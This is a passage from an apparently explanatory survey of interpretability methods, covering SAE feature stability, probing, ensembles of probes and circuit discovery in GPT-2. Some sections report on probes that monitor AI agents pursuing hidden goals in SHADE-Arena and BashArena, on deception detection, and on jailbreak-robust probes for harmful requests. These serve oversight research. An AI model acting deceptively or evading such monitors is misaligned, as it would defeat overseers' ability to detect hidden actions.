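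A random network still receives real text. The word "Paris" enters the network as the same vector each time it occurs, and the random layers preserve much of that pattern, so an SAE can learn a feature for "Paris", which is easy to describe. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, description scores fell to about chance.

The features did differ in a way that the scores didn't measure. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, most features remained tied to one or a few tokens. An SAE can therefore get a high average description score even if it has mostly found words in the input, and researchers who want to claim more need to compare that score with the score on a random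 model.

### Do different seeds give the same features?

If an SAE found the model's own features, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the two SAEs' features one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as *shared* only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. That threshold is far above chance, since among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.15.

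Two SAEs trained on the same MLP block in Pythia 160M, each with 32,768 features, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. The share of features found by only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs for the Pythia block, about 35% of an average SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

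Features that appeared in only one SAE tended to have worse descriptions, but some had clear ones. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 for detection, although its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. So a researcher who doesn't find a concept in one SAE can't conclude that the model lacks it.

The overlap also depends on the type of SAE. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs, even when similar numbers of features were active. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs with an L1 penalty, found over 90% overlap.

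### Different sizes, different features

Even if every seed gave the same result, researchers would still have to choose the dictionary's size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any size gives a *canonical* list of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of units that can't be divided further.

The first comparison was between two SAEs for GPT-2, one with 768 features and one with 1,536. In the larger SAE, 657 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller one. Adding one of these to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so it carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. For example, the larger SAE had a feature for "make sure", while the closest features in the smaller one had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with it. Adding a feature with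 a close match usually made reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. Different seeds probably explain little of the difference between the two SAEs, because both used an L1 penalty, which tends to make features more consistent across seeds.

A larger SAE is more complete, but its features may be combinations of simpler ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, with two active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, with only one active. Training for sparsity favours the nine-feature solution, although it contains no new information, and also causes feature absorption.

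Leask and colleagues looked for combinations by training a *meta-SAE*, which rebuilds another SAE's feature directions instead of a model's activations. The original SAE had 49,152 features and the meta-SAE had 2,304, with about four active for each direction. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

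The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, so its parts leave out almost half of what distinguishes them. The model may also represent Einstein as one unit whose direction overlaps with those of related concepts, and a meta-SAE would still split that unit. The evidence that small SAEs are incomplete is therefore stronger than the evidence that large ones contain the wrong units, but either is enough to reject the idea that one dictionary size gives the correct list. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits their task.

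### Unstable features in a stable subspace

A feature found by one SAE but not by a second could be noise, or the second SAE could represent the same information with different directions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated its *reappearance rate*, the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The average rate was about 75%. They classed the 52% of features with rates of at least 95% as stable and the 10% with rates of at most 5% as unstable.

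Gerasimov and colleagues report much better figures than Paulo and Belrose, but they use an easier test. They compare only the decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder weights to match. The two studies also use different models and dictionary sizes.

Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Even after 10 billion tokens of training, about 8% of features were still unstable.

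Two SAEs can disagree on every feature and still cover the same space. Suppose one run learns the three directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,\ 2,\ -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,\ -1,\ 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,\ 2,\ 2).$$

Each set has three perpendicular directions of length 1. The highest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 2/3, just below the threshold, so the two runs share no features. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

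Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features of one SAE occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions of the space they spanned approximated the unstable features of other SAEs well. But the effective size of that space was about 60% of all available dimensions, so two such spaces would overlap considerably by chance.

A synthetic experiment shows more clearly that the mechanism can work. The researchers placed 80 features in general directions in 32 dimensions and confined another 20 to a plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every SAE, while the 20 reappeared at an average rate of only about 25%. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in GPT-2 has the same origin. Hu and colleagues cite the work as an example of an explanation that may be stable at a higher level than the individual feature.

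How often features reappear when SAEs are retrained also distinguishes trained language models from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, although the feature descriptions could still score well.

### How a few very large activations distort SAEs

In many models, the most important features are the least reproducible, even if unstable features matter less on average. Delisle and Tan ranked SAE features by how much the model's prediction error rose when they set each one to zero. They counted two features from different runs as a match if their decoder cosine was at least 0.7. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 features chosen at random.

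The cause is *massive activations*, extremely large values in a few hidden dimensions at a few token positions. Because of them, a single direction accounts for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models studied. An SAE has to rebuild this direction, but it can do so in many ways. For example, if the dominant direction is the first of two coordinates, the SAE could rebuild the vector (8, 0) using one feature with direction (1, 0) at strength 8. It could also use two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), both at strength 5, whose second coordinates cancel. TopK limits only the number of active features, so if both solutions fit within the limit, the random seed can determine which one the SAE learns.

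This also explains why such features seem so important. If researchers remove one of the pair, the SAE returns (4, 3) instead of (8, 0), because nothing cancels the 3 in the second coordinate. In four models, Delisle and Tan found that this missing cancellation alone reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage from ablating a top feature. So a large ablation effect can come from the arbitrary way the SAE rebuilds one direction rather than from a concept.

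An L1 penalty makes the choice less arbitrary because it adds up the features' strengths, giving 8 for the single feature and 10 for the pair. Adding this penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 features found in another run from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. L1 had the opposite effect on the lists of hallucination neurons, but those neurons were fixed, whereas an SAE can change its directions to lower the penalty.

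Delisle and Tan also removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, this raised top-50 sharing from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Researchers with an existing SAE can get a similar improvement by excluding features that point partly along this direction from the ranking. But sharing across the whole dictionary remained between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain why the top of the ranking is unstable, but not why SAEs differ in general. The result is compatible with that of Gerasimov and colleagues, who removed random samples of stable and unstable features, because the distorted features make up only about 1% of the dictionary, and importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation across all features.

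The same direction inflates reconstruction scores. If it accounts for a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w)$ times the reported unexplained share. SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside this direction unexplained. The two Gemma 2 models were much less affected, with top-50 sharing of 87% and 92% before correction. This problem is therefore unlikely to explain the strong random baselines in Gemma 2 2B.

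### Consistency as a goal

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a goal and report it routinely. Their measure pairs up the features of two dictionaries and averages the similarity of the pairs. With suitable design choices, TopK SAEs reached 0.80 on language model activations. Because this score is an average, it doesn't show what share of features the SAEs had in common. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7.

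Some ways to improve consistency reduce how much of the variance an SAE explains. In the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but they explained 83% of the variance, while TopK SAEs with about as many active features explained 89%. The researchers avoided most of this loss by collecting features from many SAEs, removing duplicates, and starting a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. However, this method requires training the other SAEs first. Other proposals for improving consistency include tying features to examples in the data and training on text that the model itself has written.

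Song and colleagues also report that consistency correlates with the recovery of true features in synthetic data, which is a good reason to measure consistency. But consistency can't replace the other tests, because two SAEs with decoders frozen at the same random values would agree on every direction without having learned any of them from the model.

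## What does a probe show, and do sparse autoencoders or ensembles of probes improve it?

An SAE may not have a feature that matches the concept a researcher cares about. Training a probe on labelled examples always produces a direction for the concept, often an accurate one, but the accuracy may come from the choice of examples or from the classifier itself.

### Training a probe

Let $h(x)$ be the model's activation vector for text $x$ at a chosen layer and token. A logistic probe computes a score and turns it into a probability:

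$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b, \qquad P(\text{concept} \mid x) = \sigma(s(x)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(x)}}.$$

Training leaves the language model unchanged and looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i s(x_i)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if example $i$ has the concept and −1 if it doesn't. Say a probe for French gives a French sentence a score of 2. The probability is then 0.88, and the sentence contributes 0.13 to the sum. With a score of −1, the probability would be 0.27 and the contribution 1.31. A probe that always guesses has a score of 0 and an average loss of about 0.69.

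Setting the derivative to zero shows what the finished direction consists of:

$$w = \frac{1}{2\lambda N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, \sigma(-y_i s(x_i))\, h(x_i).$$

The factor $\sigma(-y_i s(x_i))$ is near 0 for examples that the probe classifies confidently and correctly, and near 1 for those it confidently misclassifies. The direction is therefore a weighted sum of activation vectors, with the most weight on difficult examples. A dataset with different difficult examples can give a different direction.

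The system prompt (the instructions at the start of a conversation) and the training settings affect a probe's performance as much as the type of classifier does. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) compared 2,000 probes for deception. The design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, more than the training data or the layer did. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an ordinary logistic regression had a median AUROC of 0.944, while a linear probe trained with settings meant for much larger probes had 0.814.

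The choice of token can also matter more than the choice of layer. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, trained probes to predict the next move of a language model navigating a grid. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20. Choosing tokens where the activations pointed towards words about direction, rather than random tokens, raised accuracy by 12 to 16 percentage points.

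### Does the accuracy come from the model or from the probe?

If there are fewer examples than dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate them perfectly, whatever their labels. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 hidden dimensions, so a probe could learn to sort 1,000 sentences labelled by coin toss. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on examples kept out of training. But if the same words occur in both sets, a probe can still do well by memorising those words.

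In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this. To check a probe for parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained a second probe of the same type to predict the tags. Because these tags have nothing to do with grammar, the second probe can only succeed by learning which word has which tag. They called predicting the random tags a *control task*, and defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

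On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the second could have come close to its score by memorising words.

This favours simple probes, though Dimofte and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how complex a probe should be. At the best layer of GPT-OSS-20B, their linear probes predicted the next move with 82% accuracy and their nonlinear ones with 87%. The extra five points could come from information that the model stores nonlinearly, or from a computation that only the probe performs.

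A linear probe can also miss information that a network uses. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) describes a small transformer trained on division modulo 97, with a nonlinear output layer in place of the usual linear one. The network was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same activations was right about 20% of the time. The linear probe also succeeded in some training runs, where the network arranged the numbers in a circle. The paper argues that ordinary language models have to store many concepts linearly because their output layer is linear. This argument applies to the activations the output layer receives, but not necessarily to intermediate steps that a nonlinear MLP block uses.

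Control tasks do not detect a *correlate*, a different property that accompanies the concept in the dataset. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that one SAE feature could pick out each of three categories of news article with an AUROC of about 0.99. They concluded that the feature was responding to text length. A probe that relies on length needn't have memorised anything, because length is a real property that the model represents.

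*Amnesic probing* tests whether the model needs the information that a probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced it in a 2021 paper of that name. They trained a linear classifier with weights $w$ and removed its direction from every activation vector:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

They then trained a new classifier on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than guessing. Finally, they passed the edited activations to the rest of the model and measured how well it still predicted words.

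In BERT's last layer, removing information about broad parts of speech lowered accuracy from about 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to about 90%. Probes could also detect where phrases begin, but removing that information left accuracy at 94%. A probe's success was therefore a poor guide to how much BERT relied on the information. The procedure also removes any correlates of part of speech that share the same directions, so the drop in accuracy shows that the model uses something in those directions, but that may not be the part of speech itself.

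### Do SAE features make better probes?

If an SAE has already separated the model's concepts, a probe should need only a few relevant features rather than thousands of coordinates. This should help most when the training data are scarce or poor. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the idea on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, and whether a sentence is grammatical.

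They used the activations at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where ordinary probes worked best. For the SAE probes, they ranked features by the absolute difference of means, as Probeless does for neurons, then trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the top 16 or 128. The SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million features. For comparison, they trained five ordinary classifiers on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. Logistic regression was most often the best of the five, so more complex classifiers rarely helped.

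If researchers try many SAE probes and report the one with the best test score, luck alone could make SAEs look useful. The study therefore chose methods without using the test data. For each dataset, it picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded that method's AUROC on the test data. It did this once with the five ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added, an approach it calls the "quiver of arrows".

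Under standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the rule picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets. Average performance fell slightly, so those probes' advantage on the validation data did not carry over to the test data. The researchers then made the task harder in four ways.

| Condition | What changed | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
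| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | best method on validation data | no average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | best method on validation data | no average gain |
| Label noise | up to half of the labels flipped | one SAE probe against logistic regression | no average gain |
| Shifted inputs | translated prompts, altered names or harder examples, in 8 datasets | one SAE probe against logistic regression | often worse |

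The last two conditions needed direct comparisons because the validation data no longer resembled the test data. With very few examples, the rule often picked SAE probes, but this means little because many methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs.

The paper's abstract calls these collections of methods "ensembles", although the rule uses only one method's predictions on each dataset. Ensembles that included SAE probes did not consistently outperform those without them. The best SAE probes also did worse on average in direct comparisons. This suggests that the ensemble result was not only due to the extra SAE probes giving the rule more chances to pick one that did well by luck, which would lower the test score. The researchers repeated the experiment in Llama 3.1 8B for every condition except shifted inputs, and SAE probes did not help there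 either.

The shifted inputs show one way SAE probes fail. In one dataset, the task is to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single feature, whose description mentions living rooms and parlours, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers tested translations of the phrase, the feature activated most strongly on the English phrase and did not activate on the French one. The feature therefore depends on the language as well as the concept in its description.

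An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It took each feature's highest activation over the whole text, rather than its activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which an SAE probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probes a better way to use the whole text. An *attention probe* learns two vectors, $q$ and $v$, and scores a text by

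$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_u e^{q \cdot h_u}},$$

where $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The vector $q$ determines which tokens count, and $v$ determines what the probe reads from them. With this competitor included, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. The paper describes a sample of 60 datasets for this experiment, but the percentages would fit one, nine and four wins out of 46, so the counts are small either way.

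Newer SAE designs did not clearly improve probing. Across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, probing performance rose slightly with publication date, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls the team's results "substantially more negative" than those the team had posted a few months earlier.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

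Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025 using a single, more practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They tested the probes on new datasets and on jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety training) that were not in the probes' training data. They also included harmless prompts that quote a harmful request, for example by asking the model to repeat it in capitals.

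A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. Single SAE features could not fit the training set. Probes with about 20 features fit it and worked on new examples of the same kind, but did noticeably worse on the new datasets and jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Part of the problem is that SAEs lose information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on the new data, so the lost information mattered mostly where the probe had to generalise. They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not yield a good sparse probe.

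The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, citing other negative results as well. The experiment alone would be weak evidence for that decision, because an AUROC of 0.999 leaves a competing method almost no room to do better. SAEs had also helped the linear probe indirectly. An SAE feature that responded to question marks led the researchers to discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and they removed this and similar clues before training either kind of probe.

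### Are SAEs better at finding unknown concepts?

The main reply to the negative results relies on this kind of discovery. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, point out that in all the unsuccessful tests, including the benchmark AxBench, researchers named the concept in advance and had labels, so they could train a classifier directly. SAEs should be more useful when researchers don't yet know which concept matters, because an SAE provides a long list of candidates to search.

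Their main evidence comes from a study by Movva and colleagues on what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis about what attracts clicks. The method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting of a language model did, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

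The second example concerns a model's own computation. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a line of verse ending in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions supported this reading. A researcher could have trained a probe for "rabbit", but only after thinking to look for it.

The two dataset flaws that Kantamneni and colleagues found are a more direct test of the reply, since nobody had specified them in advance. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one SAE feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but fired mostly on punctuation. The AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The researchers then ran an ordinary logistic probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it was also most active on punctuation.

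The second flaw was in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. An SAE feature was active on ungrammatical sentences that the dataset labels as grammatical, such as "He will can go". A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Logistic regression exposed the same kind of error.

These cases weaken but don't refute the claim that discovery requires an SAE. In both, the researchers found the flaw with an SAE before checking whether a simpler method would reveal it, and a flaw is easier to find when one knows what to look for. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed their question-mark problem with linear probes alone. An SAE also separates the differences between two groups into many features, whereas a single probe combines them in one direction. A fair comparison would give separate teams the same flawed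 datasets, some teams with SAEs and some without, and count the flaws each team found.

Errors also matter less in discovery. Peng and colleagues note that once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label data for it and test the hypothesis without the SAE. Such tests are important because feature descriptions are often wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Testing can correct an error like this, but it can't recover a concept that the SAE missed, and SAEs trained with different seeds miss different concepts.

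The reply is therefore plausible for exploring data, although the evidence comes from a few studies, and Movva is an author of both the reply and its main example. It gives less support to the idea that SAE features are the model's own units. The main example analysed texts, and its hypotheses would be just as useful if the features did not match anything a language model computes.

### Combining probes from several layers

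Another way to improve a probe is to use more of the network. An *ensemble* in the usual sense has one probe for each of several layers and averages their outputs:

$$\bar{p}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\ell=1}^{K} \sigma\big(w_\ell \cdot h_\ell(x) + b_\ell\big).$$

This can help even if every layer contains the same information, because errors that differ between probes partly cancel. Suppose each of $K$ probes gives positive examples scores that average $d$ standard deviations above those of negative ones. If the scores are normally distributed and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging the raw scores gives

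$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\,\sqrt{\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d = 1.5$, a single probe has an AUROC of 0.86. Six probes with independent errors would reach 0.995, but with a correlation of 0.8 they would reach only 0.88. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so their errors are probably highly correlated and large gains should be unusual.

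Published comparisons show mixed results. Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) tested ensembles for detecting deception in 12 models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters. The ensembles improved AUROC over single-layer probes by 29% on an insider-trading dataset and by 78% on one where models hide what they know under pressure. If these are relative gains, the single-layer probe on the second dataset can't have scored above 0.56, which is close to guessing. The best layer also varied between models and tasks, so part of the benefit may come from not having to choose one.

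*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found no such advantage. It joined the activations of all layers into one vector and trained a single probe on it. Linear probes trained this way did about as well as probes on one layer 80% of the way through the model, and small nonlinear probes did worse with all the layers than with one. An ensemble that averages the raw scores of linear probes on different layers is also a linear probe on the joined vector, but joint training fits all the weights at once, which makes it easier to overfit. An ensemble may therefore help most when no single layer works well, and very little when one does.

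In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared ensembles of probes with probes that read several layers together. They trained four designs, all reading the same six layers, on about 153,000 conversations labelled for false statements. They then tested them on SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two sets of simulated tasks in which an AI agent sometimes pursues a hidden goal. After each of the agent's steps, they inserted a question about hidden or unrequested actions and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". The table gives the AUROCs for Kimi K3, the model on which the designs differed most. For BashArena, the ranges cover both probes of each type and three wordings of the question.

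| Probe | Layers | Tokens | Trainable parameters | SHADE-Arena | BashArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | one probe each, averaged | one | 43,000 | 0.89 | 0.73–0.85 |
| Nonlinear ensemble | one probe each, averaged | one | 11.0 million | 0.94 | 0.73–0.85 |
| Covariance probe | read together | several | 5.5 million | 0.98 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Axial probe | read together | several | 8.1 million | 0.98 | 0.97–0.99 |

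The covariance probe joins the layers' activations at each token, compresses them, and classifies the text from their average and how they vary together. The axial probe is a small transformer that alternates between attention across tokens and across layers.

The nonlinear ensemble has the most parameters, so parameter count doesn't explain the ranking. However, the two better probes read several tokens and several layers at once, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. It also didn't include a single-layer probe, so it can't show how much the averaging contributes. The nonlinear ensemble may be at a disadvantage because the researchers chose its training settings using another model, and different settings raised its validation AUROC on Kimi K3 from 0.917 to 0.946. On the larger Qwen and Nemotron models, all four designs were within 0.05 of each other on SHADE-Arena.

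Reading more tokens helps in other studies too. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, attention probes had a median AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression. Changing the random seed could account for 0.5 to 1.5 points of this 3.1-point difference, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

A probe of any design may score well on one benchmark but poorly on different data. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. With a cutoff that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, their probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses, but they still considered it insufficient as a robust defence. Kumar (2026) found that linear probes for deception in the Gemma 3 models could exceed 0.96 on clean benchmarks but collapse when the data changed. An ensemble should therefore be compared with a single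 layer on new data, and that layer should be chosen without looking at the new data.

### Does an ensemble show where a concept is held?

An ensemble may succeed because different layers contain different information about the concept. But the formula above shows that averaging can also help when every layer contains the same information with different noise.

We should expect good accuracy at many layers, because something written to the residual stream at layer 5 can still be readable at layer 20. To find where a concept forms, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) therefore takes the layers with nearly the best accuracy and picks the one where the average probe score on positive examples rises most steeply. This is a better guess than the layer with the highest accuracy, but researchers train the probe at each layer separately, so the scores have no common scale. Part of a steep rise could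 come from larger weights or activations.

The direction can also change from layer to layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared the main direction for each concept at the start and end of the layers in which the model assembles it. Across 493 combinations of concept and model, the average cosine similarity was 0.285, and 91.5% of the combinations were below 0.5. Nordby and colleagues also found that directions for deception rotate gradually, and suggest this is why single-layer probes are fragile.

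Rotation doesn't mean that the original information has gone. Suppose an early layer represents a concept by adding a vector $u$ of length 1, and later layers add a perpendicular vector of length $k$ for the same concept. The cosine similarity between the old direction and the new one is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + k^2}},$$

which equals 0.285 when $k$ is about 3.4. The first vector is still there, and a probe along $u$ would give the same reading for the concept as before, plus whatever noise the later layers have added in that direction. The low similarity could therefore mean that the model has moved the concept or that it has added to it, and an ensemble could succeed in either case.

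## How is a circuit found, and would the same circuit be found again?

A probe can show that a layer contains some information, but not which parts of the model put it there or which parts use it. To find a circuit, researchers try to trace the whole path from input to output. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task *indirect object identification* (IOI).

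The usual measure of performance is the *logit difference*, here the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

To search for a circuit, researchers describe the model as a graph. In the studies below, the *nodes* are mostly attention heads and MLP blocks. A component's input is the sum of what earlier components wrote to the residual stream, and an *edge* is one term in that sum. An attention head has three inputs. Its queries and keys determine which positions it attends to, and its values determine what it copies. Each earlier component therefore has three edges to the head. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

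To test a circuit on its own, researchers must assign values to the edges outside it. They often take these values from a *counterfactual input*, a sentence with the same structure but different names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave an apple to". They run the model on this sentence, store its activations, and then run it on the original sentence with the stored values on every excluded edge. Those edges still carry information the two sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next, but not which name the original sentence repeats.

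### How researchers score the edges

*Activation patching* gives the exact effect of a single edge. If $a_e$ is the edge's activation on the original sentence $x$, $a'_e$ is its activation on the counterfactual one, and $m$ is the logit difference, the effect is

$$\Delta_e = m(x \text{ with } a_e \text{ replaced by } a'_e) - m(x).$$

This takes a separate run for every edge and every sentence. With GPT-2 small and 1,000 sentences, that means about 32 million runs.

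*Attribution patching* estimates all of these effects at once from the gradient, which measures how fast $m$ changes as each activation changes:

$$\Delta_e \approx (a'_e - a_e) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_e}.$$

*Edge attribution patching* (EAP) is attribution patching applied to edges. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per sentence, however many edges there are.

The estimate is exact only if $m$ changes linearly with the activation. Suppose an activation is 3 on the original sentence and −1 on the counterfactual one, and it affects the logit difference only through a ReLU. Patching it lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0, an effect of −3. The gradient at 3 is 1, so attribution patching gives −4. If we used the gradient at −1 instead, the estimate would be 0.

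*Integrated gradients* reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. In the example, the gradient is 1 for three quarters of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.75. Multiplying that by −4 gives the correct effect of −3. One version, EAP-IG-inputs, moves gradually from one sentence's token vectors to the other's. With five steps, it takes roughly five times as much computation as EAP. Another version, EAP-IG-activations, interpolates the activations in each layer separately, so the computation it needs also grows with the number of layers.

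A *learned mask* gives every edge a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of its original activation to keep. Training adjusts all the numbers together so that the output stays close to the full model's, with a penalty for keeping many edges. This requires a training run and much more memory, but unlike the other methods it accounts for how edges work in combination.

Wang and colleagues did their search largely by hand. They used a form of patching that affects only chosen paths, found the heads that directly influence the logits, then the heads that influence those, and so on backwards. Their circuit has 26 heads and works in three steps:

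1. **Find the repeated name.** Some heads detect that "John" has already occurred.
2. **Suppress it.** Other heads use this signal to direct attention away from "John".
3. **Copy the remaining name.** "Name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and raise its score.

### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the full model when everything outside it is patched. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ to a network $N$ as

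$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the logit difference with every edge patched. A score of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the model.

A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the model uses. To check for this, Wang and colleagues remove the same set of nodes $K$ from the circuit and from the model, and compare what remains. The circuit is complete if

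$$|m(C \setminus K) - m(N \setminus K)|$$

is small for *every* set $K$ of nodes in the circuit.

Suppose a model has a detector for repeated names (D), a head that suppresses the repeated name (S) and a mover that copies the other name (M). It also has a backup mover (B), which normally adds only a little to the logit difference but does M's copying when M fails. A researcher finds the three-node circuit D, S and M. With everything patched, the logit difference is 0.

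| Nodes removed | Logit difference of circuit | Logit difference of model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

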